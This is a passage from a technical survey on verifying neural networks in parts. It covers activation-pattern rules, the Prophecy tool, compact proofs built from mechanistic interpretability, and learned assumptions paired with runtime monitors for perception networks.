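2. Otherwise, the method frees all the neurons in the last hidden layer and asks the solver again. It continues backwards, one layer at a time, until the rule fails.
3. It restores the layer that made the rule fail and tries to free the neurons there one by one.

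For the input (1, −1), the signature is "n₁₁ on, n₁₂ off, n₂₁ on, n₂₂ off". The rule still holds without the conditions on the second-layer neurons, but it depends on both first-layer conditions. These two conditions, n₁₁ on and n₁₂ off, define the wedge described above.

The number of solver calls is at most the number of layers plus the width of the widest layer, a total of 56 for an ACAS Xu network, whereas trying every pattern would take an exponential number. But each call is itself a verification problem, and the resulting pattern is minimal, though a shorter one may exist.

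### Learning patterns from many inputs

The other method uses the solver much less. It runs the network on a data set and records, for each input, which neurons in a chosen layer are on and whether the output satisfies P. A decision-tree learner then looks for a short series of tests, each checking whether one neuron is on or off, that predicts whether P is satisfied. Each path through the tree is a layer pattern. The method discards any pattern that has an exception in the data, ranks the rest by support, and checks each with one solver query.

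Gopinath and colleagues illustrate this with five inputs to the small network:

| Input | n₁₁ | n₁₂ | Is y₁ > y₂? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |

The tree yields the pattern "n₁₁ on, n₁₂ off", which misses (1, 0). Any first-layer pattern that included (1, 0) would also include (4, 3), which has the same on/off states but the opposite answer. Because (1, 0) is in the range used in the first proof for this network, no first-layer on/off pattern could have served as the intermediate condition there. The second-layer pattern "n₂₁ on, n₂₂ off" does work, because it holds for exactly the inputs with y₁ > y₂. It could also have been used to prove the property on the widened range, where the first-layer box failed.

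A learned pattern has no exceptions in the training data because the method discards patterns that have them, but it remains a conjecture until a solver proves it. If the solver finds a counterexample, the method strengthens the pattern by adding every neuron in the layer that had the same state for all the training inputs that match the pattern. The stronger pattern still matches all of those inputs. If the proof fails again, the method requires every neuron in the layer to have the state it had on one of those inputs. If that proof also fails, the method discards the pattern.

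One experiment in the 2019 paper gives an idea of how many errors unproved rules can cause. Gopinath and colleagues took an accurate MNIST classifier with eight hidden layers and used patterns learned at an early layer as a shortcut. If an image matched a pattern, they returned the predicted digit and skipped the remaining layers. They kept only patterns that were at least 98 per cent accurate on separate validation images. The shortcut cut running time by 22 per cent, but accuracy fell from 99.43 to 99.03 per cent, an increase from 57 to 97 errors per 10,000 images. That loss of accuracy may be reasonable in exchange for speed, but rules with exceptions can't be used as assumptions in a proof.

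### Splitting an ACAS Xu proof

Gopinath and colleagues prove that an input assumption A implies an output guarantee B by showing that A implies a layer pattern σ and that σ implies B. This is the sequential rule with σ as the intermediate condition.

A layer pattern is a box that lacks many of the usual bounds. CoVeNN's boxes give every neuron a lower and an upper bound, but in a pattern a neuron that is on can have any value above 0, and a free neuron can have any value at all. The first piece therefore has less to guarantee, and one pattern can suit many input ranges, but the second piece can assume less.

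Gopinath and colleagues tested the idea on one ACAS Xu network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, using 384,221 inputs with known answers. Learning patterns took about 45 seconds per layer. They then chose three properties that require the advice "clear of conflict". The original publication misstated these properties, so the table follows the corrected version. For all three, the same learned pattern at layer 5 covered the most relevant data. It covered about 109,000 inputs in the whole data set. They used Reluplex as the solver.

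| Property | Situation | Training inputs covered | Time using the pattern | Time without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a distant intruder to one side, flying the opposite way | 195 of 195 | 7 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 2 | an intruder on either side, flying the opposite way, at a wide range of distances and speeds | 5,276 of 7,618 | 2 hours 10 minutes for the longest job | no answer after 12 hours |
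| 3 | a very distant, slow intruder in any direction | 256 of 441 | 1 hour 30 minutes for the longest job | about 5 hours |

Only the proof of property 1 uses the sequential rule. Reluplex couldn't prove that the learned pattern implies "clear of conflict" until Gopinath and colleagues constrained nearly the whole layer, 48 of its 50 neurons. With this stronger pattern, proving the first contract took 2 minutes and the second took 5. The reported support of 109,000 is for the weaker pattern they started with.

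For properties 2 and 3, no single pattern covered all the training inputs in A, so Gopinath and colleagues recorded the states of the first five layers for each covered input. This gave many small convex regions, and they checked in parallel that the network gives the right advice on each. They then placed boxes inside these regions and checked the rest of A, again in parallel. This amounts to using the activations to guide where to divide the input range. The times are for the longest single job, and without the total computing time it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the patterns rather than from running many jobs at once.

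Today's best verifiers are much faster on ACAS Xu networks, so the times are mainly of historical interest. Property 1 is still a useful example because a condition derived from data linked two separate proofs.

### Prophecy in 2025

In the first version of this method, users had to edit the code for each new task and call the solver themselves. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents an automated tool that learns rules, tests them on separate data and tries to prove them with the solver Marabou. The tool can also apply the rules while a network is in use to flag outputs that are likely to be wrong.

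Prophecy's rules can compare a neuron with any threshold, not just with 0. One such rule, "If n₁₁ ≥ 1 and n₁₂ ≤ 2, then y₁ > y₂", succeeds at the first layer of the small network, where on/off patterns fail. Thresholds don't help with the widened range, because they still limit each neuron separately, as a box does.

To prove a rule for a class, Prophecy takes the rule with the most support and draws two boxes just large enough to hold the supporting data, one around the inputs and one around the layer's values. For each rival class, Marabou searches for an input in the first box whose layer values are in the second and for which the network scores the rival higher. If Marabou finds one or runs out of time, Prophecy fixes the layer's values to those of one supporting input and tries again. If that also fails, it fixes the input itself.

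A success on the first attempt proves the rule only inside the boxes, and an input outside them may satisfy the pattern but get a different class. The later attempts prove almost nothing, because they fix the layer's values to those from a correctly classified 5. Unless connections skip the layer, these values determine the output, so the answer must be 5. Prophecy also keeps its results for the rival classes it has already ruled out, so a final "proved" may apply to the whole box for some rival classes and to a single point for others.

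Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate the tool on an MNIST classifier with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. A rule for the digit 5, supported by 4,332 training images, took 15 seconds to prove on the first attempt. It sets thresholds at the last layer, whose ten neurons appear to be the scores for the ten digits. If so, the rule nearly restates the answer, since it requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and the scores for eight of the other digits to be below 1,800. The upper limit for 9 is 2,664, so the thresholds alone would allow 9 to score higher than 5, and the boxes around the data must have ruled this out.

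A rule for the digit 2 is a better test because it applies one layer earlier, to 15 of 32 neurons, though it has less support (917 training images). Marabou ruled out the digits 4 to 9 on the first attempt but timed out on 0, 1 and 3, and the whole run took 20 minutes. Only the final layer comes after this cut, so checking the second piece alone would be a small problem. But Prophecy gives Marabou the entire network, including the convolutional layers, with the boxes as extra constraints. This rules out values at the cut that no input in the box can produce, but it loses the reduction in problem size that a cut is meant to provide.

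The tool learns MNIST rules that predict the network will classify an image correctly, but Marabou can prove only that the network gives a certain answer, because the network's weights don't determine what the image shows. Of the test images that matched the rule for 2, 94.7 per cent were 2s that the network classified correctly. Some of the rest could be other digits that the network classified as 2s, which wouldn't contradict anything Marabou proved.

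The same problem arose for a network that predicts aerofoil noise. Gopinath and colleagues learned rules for when its error stays below 0.192, but the true noise level is unknown for new inputs. For the proof, they replaced this property with a weaker one, which requires the output to stay within 0.192 of the range of outputs seen in the supporting data.

### Rules for a vision-language model

Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP told cars from trucks with 98 per cent accuracy on 5,173 images, and they looked for rules that predict whether CLIP's answer is right. They recorded 263,168 values for each image at one point in the 18th block of the image encoder. Learning the rules took 81 seconds, so this step was practical despite the network's size.

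To get enough mistakes to learn from, they used a sample of 400 images that CLIP classified correctly and 97 that it got wrong. The published percentages imply that the test portion had 100 right answers and 49 wrong. The base rates in the last column come from these counts.

| What the rule predicts | Test images that matched | Prediction true | Precision | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
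| CLIP is right | 103 | 69 | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| CLIP is wrong | 11 | 4 | 36.4% | 32.9% |

Neither rule does noticeably better than the base rate. Both were perfect on the training data, but with about 350 training images and more than a quarter of a million values to choose from, a learner can easily find thresholds that happen to separate the two groups. These results don't support Gopinath and colleagues' claim that the rules "show potential in capturing the logic that impacts VLM [vision-language model] behavior."

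A second experiment produced separate rules for cars and trucks. Of the test images that matched the rule for correctly classified cars, 59 per cent were correctly classified cars, compared with 34 per cent of the whole test set. But CLIP classified 70 per cent of the cars in the test set correctly, so a rule that matched all the cars and nothing else would have done better.

Even an accurate rule at this point in CLIP would be hard to use in a proof by parts, because the recorded values are the input to an MLP, and the residual stream carries information around that MLP to later layers.

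### How the approach compares with CoVeNN

Duong and colleagues write that no earlier technique for verifying networks in parts could handle the scale or complexity of RESNET36. The 2025 paper doesn't contradict this, because its MNIST classifier is small and its CLIP experiment used a much larger model but involved no proofs.

Patterns also depend heavily on the choice of layer. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues warned that a rule taken from a layer too close to the output can cover nearly everything and explain little. The new tool can learn rules at every fully connected layer and then try to prove the one with the most support. This removes a manual step, but choosing by support probably favours late layers, where the network's output is nearly determined and a rule with a few thresholds can cover most of a class. The rule for the digit 5 seems to be an example.

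CoVeNN uses samples only to set its targets. Prophecy learns from a fixed data set, and its 2025 version also uses the data to decide where the proof applies. If the data set lacks some kind of input, the proved region will probably lack it too. For local robustness, the data set may contain no inputs from A except the original image, though a user could generate more by sampling from A.

Both methods refine their rules more crudely than CoVeNN does. The 2019 method strengthens a pattern when σ fails to imply B, but it can't adjust the pattern when A fails to imply σ. The 2025 tool goes directly from a box to a single list of values.

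Learned patterns might work well with CoVeNN. A pattern involves a few neurons that seem to decide the output, and CoVeNN could tighten the ranges of those neurons first instead of starting with the widest ranges. An error in the pattern would waste some time but couldn't cause a false proof.

### Invariants that hold across layers

Activation states can also make a search easier when they come from only one input. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, use them to explain individual decisions. A logical explanation is a condition on the input that guarantees a certain class. Their method uses a general-purpose solver to prove that one example can't get any other class, then extracts a broader condition from the proof by Craig interpolation.

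Without further help, the solver never finished on networks with more than four hidden layers of 50 neurons. Kolárik and colleagues therefore fix every neuron to its state on the example and add these states, which form the activation signature, to the explanation so that it still holds for the original network. Fixing every neuron worked best on medical data and traffic signs, where the image networks had up to 14 layers, but it timed out on some of the deeper networks for digits and other small images. A compromise was usually the fastest or second fastest method. It leaves free the neurons whose states change between the example and a nearby input of another class.

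In tests on small networks that predict heart-attack risk, every explanation found with neurons fixed contained the corresponding one found without fixing. Fixing neurons restricts an explanation to one convex region, which might be expected to make it cover fewer inputs, but Kolárik and colleagues suggest that interpolation generalizes better when the constraints are simpler. They ran this comparison with an interpolation setting that stays close to the example. With weaker settings, the two explanations often overlapped without either containing the other.

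They also tried a version that works layer by layer. It treats the network as a process in which each layer is one step, and looks for an invariant Inv(z, ℓ), a formula about the values z at layer ℓ, that meets three conditions:

- The chosen example satisfies it at the input.
- If it holds at one layer, it holds at the next.
- If it holds at the output, the network gives the right class.

This is the same induction that justifies the sequential rule for K pieces, with Inv(z, ℓ) as the intermediate condition at layer ℓ. The formula can give each layer its own bounds, which makes the invariant a compact way to write a chain of contracts. A bound that stays the same across layers, such as "neuron 3 never exceeds 2", is harder to satisfy because every layer has different weights. The solver generates candidate bounds of both kinds from a set of templates, keeps those that pass the first two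 conditions, and checks whether together they guarantee the class.

Kolárik and colleagues tested this version on the heart-attack data and an obesity data set, which have 13 and 15 inputs. The search mostly timed out when neurons were free and ran much faster when they were fixed. They measured only running time, so it isn't clear how far the invariants hold beyond the examples they started from. The method timed out on every image benchmark. They present the work as a proof of concept that depends heavily on a good choice of templates.

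## Mechanistic explanations as a source of component rules

Patterns like those Prophecy learns record which neuron values go with an answer, but they don't explain how the network gets from those values to the answer. Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for that explanation by studying a trained network's weights and activations and trying to reconstruct the algorithm it carries out. They usually describe the algorithm in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as an edge in an image or a word's part of speech. A circuit is a set of components, such as neurons or attention heads, that together carry out some task.

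A mechanistic explanation already divides the network into parts, and a description of what one part passes to the next could serve as an intermediate condition. This can help with a proof only if the network has parts with separable functions. The explanation must also hold on every input that satisfies the assumption, including inputs nobody has studied. It must be precise enough to state formally, and checking it must take less computation than checking the whole network.

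### From a sentence to contracts

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied small transformers whose attention head fits the description "copies the largest number in the list" well. Each model reads a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one layer with one attention head, and no MLP or layer normalization.

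The head scores each number in the list, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average of what it reads from the numbers. On average, a number's score rises by 1.24 when the number rises by 1, which makes its weight about 3.4 times as large. If one number gets all the weight, its output score is about 21.7 above the others. A skip connection also carries the last number in the list directly to the output, where it changes each output score by about 2.5.

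If these averages were exact, the researcher's sentence would translate into three contracts:

1. If the largest number exceeds every other number by at least 2, the head gives it at least 79 per cent of the weight.
2. If a number has at least 79 per cent of the weight, the head puts its output score at least 12.5 above any other.
3. For every list, the skip connection changes the difference between two output scores by at most 5.1.

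Together they imply that the largest number wins by at least 7.4 whenever the assumption of the first contract holds.

The averages aren't exact, so the contracts need error bounds. A number's position in the list also affects its score, by about 0.3 on average. If every score could be off by 0.3, the guaranteed weight would fall to 68 per cent and the final margin to 2.7. If every score could be off by 0.6, the guaranteed weight would be 54 per cent, and the skip connection could overturn the head's lead of only 1.7. The proof would then fail, even though the sentence about the head would still be a good summary.

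### Proving the accuracy of a small transformer

Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists, and the models were right on 99.92 per cent of them on average. For each model, they proved lower bounds on its accuracy. Such a bound allows some wrong answers, which an ordinary contract doesn't. But the proofs certify groups of lists and count all other lists as errors, so the certified lists could serve as the assumption of a contract.

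Each proof combines a program that computes a lower bound on accuracy from the model's weights with a mathematical argument that the bound holds for any model with this architecture. Only the program has to run again when the weights change, which is an advantage over the contracts in earlier sections, whose conditions may stop working after retraining. The team measured a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations the program performs.

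They devised 102 proof strategies. The simplest runs the model on every list. The second, the cubic proof, uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average. A model is right on the list 5, 9, 40, 12 if it is right on certain simpler lists, such as 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12. These have the same largest and last numbers and at most one other value. The proof also assumes the worst possible order. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, instead of its fourth power.

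The other 100 strategies are variants of a sub-cubic proof, which avoids checking every combination of three numbers. The proof uses more of the explanation, namely that the head's scores depend mainly on the size of the number it is reading and very little on the last number in the list. It can therefore put all numbers well below the largest into one group and assume the worst copying behaviour found in that group. It also bounds several parts of the model separately and adds the bounds.

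Adding up separate worst cases loses precision, as with the boxes in earlier sections, but one of the team's tricks recovers part of the loss. Suppose one part contributes y and another contributes −y + z, where y is 0 or 10 and z lies between 0 and 0.1. The total is z, which is never negative, but the separate minimums are 0 and −10, which add up to −10. The trick moves the second part's average over z, −y + 0.05, to the first part. The first part is then always 0.05 and the remainder is never below −0.05, which gives the correct minimum of 0. In the basic sub-cubic proof, this trick raised the average bound from 35 to 70 per cent.

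The table shows the average results over the 151 models.

| Strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| run every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| sub-cubic, with attention scores reduced mainly to number size | 2²² | 67.5% |
| the same, with a cruder error bound | 2²² | 28.4% |
| sub-cubic, with a simplified skip connection | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
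| the same, with a cruder error bound | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every list, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. Its advantage grows with the length of the list. According to the team's formulas, going from four numbers to ten would multiply the number of operations by about 170 billion for the full check and by about six for the cubic proof. A further sixteenfold reduction in operations is much less worthwhile, because it lowers the proved accuracy by 25 points.

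Gross and colleagues also found that shorter proofs tended to leave less of the model's behaviour unexplained. They measured the unexplained part by counting the free parameters that remain once the proof's structural claims are granted. Proofs that reduced attention to a single pattern gave tighter bounds for models that fitted the pattern better. In the family of proofs with the clearest trend, the fit accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the bounds.

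Later work has used compact proofs mainly to grade explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, for example by composing two permutations. It turned a new explanation and earlier ones into proofs, and the new explanation gave tighter bounds from shorter proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to test explanations from any source, with tight bounds as a sign of accuracy and short proofs as a sign of simplicity. The group-operation networks are small enough to verify without an explanation. Five objects, for example, have 120 permutations, so a computer can try all 14,400 pairs.

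### Unexplained remainders that add up

In the list models, the attention scores come from a product of four matrices. Nearly all of this product consists of one pattern, in which the score rises with the size of the number. By the standard measure, this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so replacing the whole product with it causes only a small error.

Gross and colleagues tried to save more computation by simplifying each matrix before multiplying. Each simplification again left a small remainder, and the proof had to allow for the remainders combining in the worst possible way. The error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the accuracy bound became trivial. The remainders look like noise, with no known structure that explains why they mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks this cancellation has no short explanation.

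*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general form of the problem for networks with many layers. It uses a crosscoder, which extends the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to describe a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. A crosscoder uses one shared list to describe many layers at once. Multiplying the active features by the crosscoder's weights for a layer gives a reconstruction, which is an approximate copy of that layer's activations.

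Suppose the true activations at layer l−1 lie within a distance εₗ₋₁ of their reconstruction. Suppose also that layer l increases distances by at most a factor Kₗ, and that it maps the reconstruction at layer l−1 to within tₗ of the reconstruction at layer l. The error at layer l is then at most

εₗ = Kₗεₗ₋₁ + tₗ.

This is a chain of contracts in which each intermediate condition is a ball around a reconstruction. If every t is 0.01, an error that starts at 0 can reach about 10 after ten layers when every K is 2, but only 0.1 when every K is 1.

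Much of tₗ comes from interactions between features that feed the same neuron. In TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories, the crosscoder study found that the strongest feature supplied on average only 30 per cent of the total feature input to an MLP neuron. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60 per cent with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model, and the paper presents a proof of overall performance as possible only in principle.

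### Axioms for an explanation with several steps

Researchers often test the steps of an explanation one at a time, which can miss errors that build up from step to step. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues proposed axioms that also test the steps in combination. They divide the network into pieces and match each piece to one step of the explanation. At each cut, a function α translates the activations into the explanation's symbols, and a function γ translates symbols back into activations. The table gives the four main axioms for the cut after piece k.

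| Axiom | What has to agree | Concerns composition? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the translated activations at the cut, and the symbols that the first k steps produce from the input | yes |
| 2 | the translated activations at the cut, and the symbols that step k produces from the translated activations at the previous cut | no |
| 3 | the network's output, and its output when the first k steps replace the first k pieces | yes |
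| 4 | the network's output, and its output when step k alone replaces piece k | no |

The two sides must agree with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs drawn from a chosen distribution. If ε were 0 and the agreement covered every input, Axiom 1 would follow from Axiom 2 by the same induction that justifies the sequential rule. When exceptions are allowed, failures can add up, so if each of 20 steps fails on a different 5 per cent of inputs, the whole chain might fail on every input. Palumbo and colleagues point out that earlier studies typically offered this kind of evidence for Axioms 2 and 4 but not for Axioms 1 and 3.

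They applied the axioms to a two-block transformer that decides 2-SAT problems. Each problem is a formula with ten clauses and up to five true-or-false variables, and the model must determine whether some assignment of values makes the formula true. The model classified 99.76 per cent of test formulas correctly. According to the explanation, the first block turns the text into a list of clauses. In the second block, 34 MLP neurons each respond to formulas that certain assignments satisfy, and the final layer outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is on.

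The first step matched the network's internal values on the whole test set, as long as the order of the two terms in a clause didn't count. The second step was less accurate. Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of the 34 neurons, one using decision trees and a simpler one that lists the assignments each neuron responds to. They report each ε as the upper end of a confidence interval:

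| | Decision trees | Simple lists |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch in which neurons are on | 18.2% | 30.9% |
| Change in the final answer when the explanation replaces the first two pieces | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The simple lists predicted the internal values less accurately but the answer more accurately. An explanation can evidently model a network's output well and still be wrong about the values that cross a cut, and a proof by parts depends on getting those values right.

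The tests of Axioms 3 and 4 also check less than a contract would. A neuron counts as on when its activation is above 0.5, so a contract would have to cover every activation above 0.5. The tests cover only the value that γ chooses, which is 2 for every "on" neuron. Without this boost, the replacement changed the answer on about 25 per cent of formulas for the decision trees and 13 per cent for the simple lists, which suggests that "above 0.5" is too weak as an intermediate condition.

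Palumbo and colleagues also tested an explanation by Neel Nanda and co-authors of a network that adds two numbers modulo 113. According to the explanation, the network represents the numbers as sines and cosines and combines them with trigonometric identities. The explanation matched the network perfectly on the test inputs, but the test treated two intermediate states of the second step as equal whenever they had the same later effects. When Palumbo and colleagues instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the second step failed completely, with an ε of 1. They acknowledge that the looser comparison limits what the test can show about internal behaviour.

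### Circuits with proved guarantees

Checking axioms on a test set doesn't guarantee that they hold for other inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to find circuits with guarantees that hold over continuous ranges of inputs. Its main algorithm starts with the whole network and tries removing one neuron or convolutional filter at a time by fixing its activation, for example at 0. It keeps a removal only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit's outputs stay within δ of the full network's for every input in the range.

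The result is a contract about the full network. If the circuit's score for class 5 is more than 2δ above its score for every other class throughout the range, the network must also predict class 5 there.

The ranges are small neighbourhoods around the images in a batch, and the algorithm produces a separate circuit for each batch. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover all images of a 5, or even all the images in the data set. The table compares this method with the usual approach, which checks only sampled inputs. "Robust" means the circuit stayed within δ of the network throughout the neighbourhoods.

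| Data set | Components, sampled | Robust, sampled | Time, sampled | Components, proved | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 19.2 | 50 min |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 15.8 | 10 min |
| traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet (images from an aircraft) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 3 min |

All the proved circuits were robust, and they needed at most about three more components on average. Most of the sampled circuits failed even though they agreed with the network on the sampled inputs.

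A second guarantee concerns the values assigned to the removed components. Setting them to 0 or to their average is somewhat arbitrary, and a circuit may match the network for one choice but not for another. Hadad and colleagues therefore searched for circuits that stay within δ for all values of the removed components that the network can produce over a given input range. This guarantee covers only the chosen images themselves. Between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits found with zeros or averages met this stricter standard, depending on the data set and the choice of value.

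### Do networks have separable parts?

The list models and the 2-SAT model divide into parts with separate jobs. The list models score and copy in separate operations, and the 2-SAT model reads the clauses in one block and evaluates them in the other. Larger language models seem harder to divide this way. A single neuron in them often responds to several unrelated things, which is why researchers use sparse autoencoders and crosscoders. Features can also spread across several layers, so when the network is cut into pieces, no single piece contains them.

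The crosscoder study gives some idea of how entangled the features are. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in the middle layer, an ordinary crosscoder retained 10 per cent of the performance recovered by its full reconstruction. A crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty on interactions retained 63 per cent. The language model was the same in both cases, so part of the entanglement came from the crosscoder's description of the model. With a much stronger penalty, the full reconstruction lost half its fidelity.

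Redundancy can also make a component's role hard to identify. Researchers often remove a component to find out what it does, a technique called ablation, but another component may do the same job or take over after the removal. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a transformer with 1,218 parameters and two attention heads that repeats a pattern found earlier in its input. Removing either head left its accuracy at 100 per cent, so someone who removed one head at a time could conclude that neither matters. However, the two heads behaved differently when the inputs changed slightly.

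A network may also contain several correct circuits. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components. Component 1 equals x₂, components 2 and 3 equal x₁, components 4 and 5 are 1 when the inputs differ, and component 6 is always 0. The network outputs 1 when an odd number of components are 1, so its output always equals x₂. Component 1 computes this on its own, and so do components 2 and 4 together, so the network has two correct circuits that share no components.

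Redundancy doesn't rule out a proof. A contract only has to show that a component's guarantee is sufficient, so the proof can rely on either circuit. But the other components still run in the real network, and the proof has to bound what they add. This is difficult for a backup head that contributes only when the main head fails, because separate bounds on the two heads don't exclude the case where both fail at once, even if that never happens.

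### From the studied inputs to every input

The compact proofs cover every possible input, a major advantage over proofs about neighbourhoods. For larger models, the evidence that explanations hold beyond the inputs studied is much weaker.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* tested a published claim that heads 0.1 and 0.10 in the first layer of GPT-2 small detect repeated words. For each of 60 prompts with a repeated name, it tried to prove that the token receiving the most attention stays the same when every number representing the prompt can change by up to ε.

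| | Head behaves as described | Proved, ε = 0.0005 | Proved, ε = 0.001 | Proved, ε = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0.10 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| Head 0.1 | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Both heads | not given | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

A failed proof doesn't show that the head's behaviour changes, but loose bounds probably explain little of the difference. In a wider test of first-layer attention, the method proved stability in 70 per cent of cases, and searches for counterexamples suggested that at most 73 per cent could be proved. The changes tested were also small. The paper estimates that an ε between 0.001 and 0.002 is 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token, so even the successful proofs don't cover replacing one word. Its results for later layers are less secure because they rely on an error estimate from samples, which could be too low even after being multiplied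 by a safety factor.

Stability can also be misleading. In the small two-head model, one head's attention was more stable because it responded less to the input. With that head removed, the model withstood every attack tried. With the responsive head removed instead, accuracy under the stronger attacks fell to 90 per cent. The head that more often satisfied the easily stated guarantee "attention stays the same" was therefore the less useful one in this model.

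Changes of wording are a harder test. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) compared the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase. They used sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which are similar but imitate an MLP instead of reconstructing activations. Across five model families, replacing one word with a synonym left an average overlap of between 0.37 and 0.79, where 1 means that all the features stayed the same. The lowest overlap was for GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, where roughly 11 of the 20 features stayed in the top 20. After a full rephrasing, the overlap for that autoencoder fell to 0.13, or four or five features.

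Some of this may reflect real changes in the models. GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction for 21 per cent of the one-word replacements, and an explanation that stayed the same in those cases would be incomplete. The cause makes little difference for a contract, though, because a component rule that assumes certain features are active won't apply to a paraphrase that switches them off.

### Precision and cost

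Researchers label features with phrases such as "a pathogen sense of culture", which no verifier can check, but the features themselves are easier to formalize. In GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, a feature is active when a weighted sum of the values in the residual stream exceeds a threshold. A contract can use this single linear inequality even if the label is wrong.

It then matters how closely the replacement approximates the original layer. Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to bound the largest difference between the two in any coordinate. For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the bound was below 1, but the perturbed inputs changed the residual stream itself by about that much. The match was worse in later layers. Attacks also found larger actual errors there, so loose bounds weren't the only cause.

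Retraining the autoencoder at layer 6 to make verification easier reduced the proved bound by about 90 per cent and the average number of active features by 81 per cent, to 13.9. Having fewer active features should make the description easier to read. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed in place when the input changed.

Whether explanations reduce the work of verification depends on how researchers check them. In the list models, the explanation removed nearly all the checking work, but people had to find it and write the proofs by hand. Gross and colleagues also could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying. Automated circuit discovery needs less human work, but each query contains both the circuit and the full network. This makes it larger than an ordinary query about the network, so proving a circuit doesn't get around a verifier's size limits.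 A proved circuit could still save time if engineers could use it in place of the full network to check many properties over the same inputs.

A direct comparison would settle more than these examples can, but nobody appears to have done one. Researchers could take one network and one property, derive one intermediate condition from an explanation and another from a tool like CoVeNN, and compare the total effort each proof takes.

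### A block-by-block proof for a language model

For one-layer models, researchers have used an explanation to prove a result about the whole network. For GPT-2, they have proved bounds on single layers and on the attention of single heads. Ladner and Althoff propose connecting such results with what is essentially the sequential rule, using a box as the intermediate condition between successive transformer blocks. For each block, the verifier also bounds the difference between the real computation and its interpretable replacement.

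They haven't completed such a proof. In their experiments, each layer's input set comes from sampled activations, so no contract connects it to earlier layers. Near the sparse autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2, the sets they can handle are about five times too small for the blocks to fit together.

Ladner and Althoff suggest giving the verifier more time, enlarging the next block's box or retraining some of the blocks. A larger box would be easier to fit into, but it could loosen the bounds on every later block. Retraining looks more promising because it worked well for the autoencoder, but in that experiment they changed only the autoencoder, not GPT-2.

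## Conditions learned from data and guarantees that hold only for most inputs

The assumptions in earlier sections were all sets of numbers, such as a range for each pixel or a box at a cut. Many requirements for a camera system depend on a condition that people can see but can't write in that form. A carmaker might want to prove that a network never steers far left when the road bends right, but nobody knows how to express "the road bends right" as a constraint on millions of pixel values. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes the same limit in VNN-LIB, the field's standard query language, which at that time allowed only linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. VNN-LIB 2.0 can also refer to hidden layers, but somebody still has to supply the condition.

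### A classifier as the assumption

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, learned the condition from examples. Their method has five steps:

1. People label a set of images by whether the road bends right.
2. Engineers train a small classifier h to predict these labels from the values at a late layer of the main network. It must get every training image right.
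3. They record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in that layer over the training images. These ranges form a box.
4. A verifier searches the box for values that h classifies as a right bend and that the remaining layers turn into a far-left output. If there are none, the property holds throughout the box.
5. While the network is in use, a runtime monitor checks whether each image's values lie in the box and raises an alarm if they don't.

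The verifier never handles the pixels or the early layers, which contain most of the neurons.

The sequential rule's intermediate condition here is "inside the box, and h outputs 1". The verifier proves the second contract, that this condition rules out a far-left output. The first contract, that every image of a right bend produces values that satisfy the condition, is unproven. The monitor checks whether the values are inside the box, one image at a time. For the part about h, Cheng and colleagues at first assume that h is right about every image because it is right about the training images.

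Letting every pixel take any value and bounding the late layer from there would give a box that needs no monitor. But that box would cover all possible images, including ones without any texture, which no camera on a road would record. The verifier would then find counterexamples that experts reject as unrealistic. Tighter bounds wouldn't solve this, because the network can receive those inputs. The ranges from the training data exclude many of them, but may also exclude some real images.

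### Results for the Audi network

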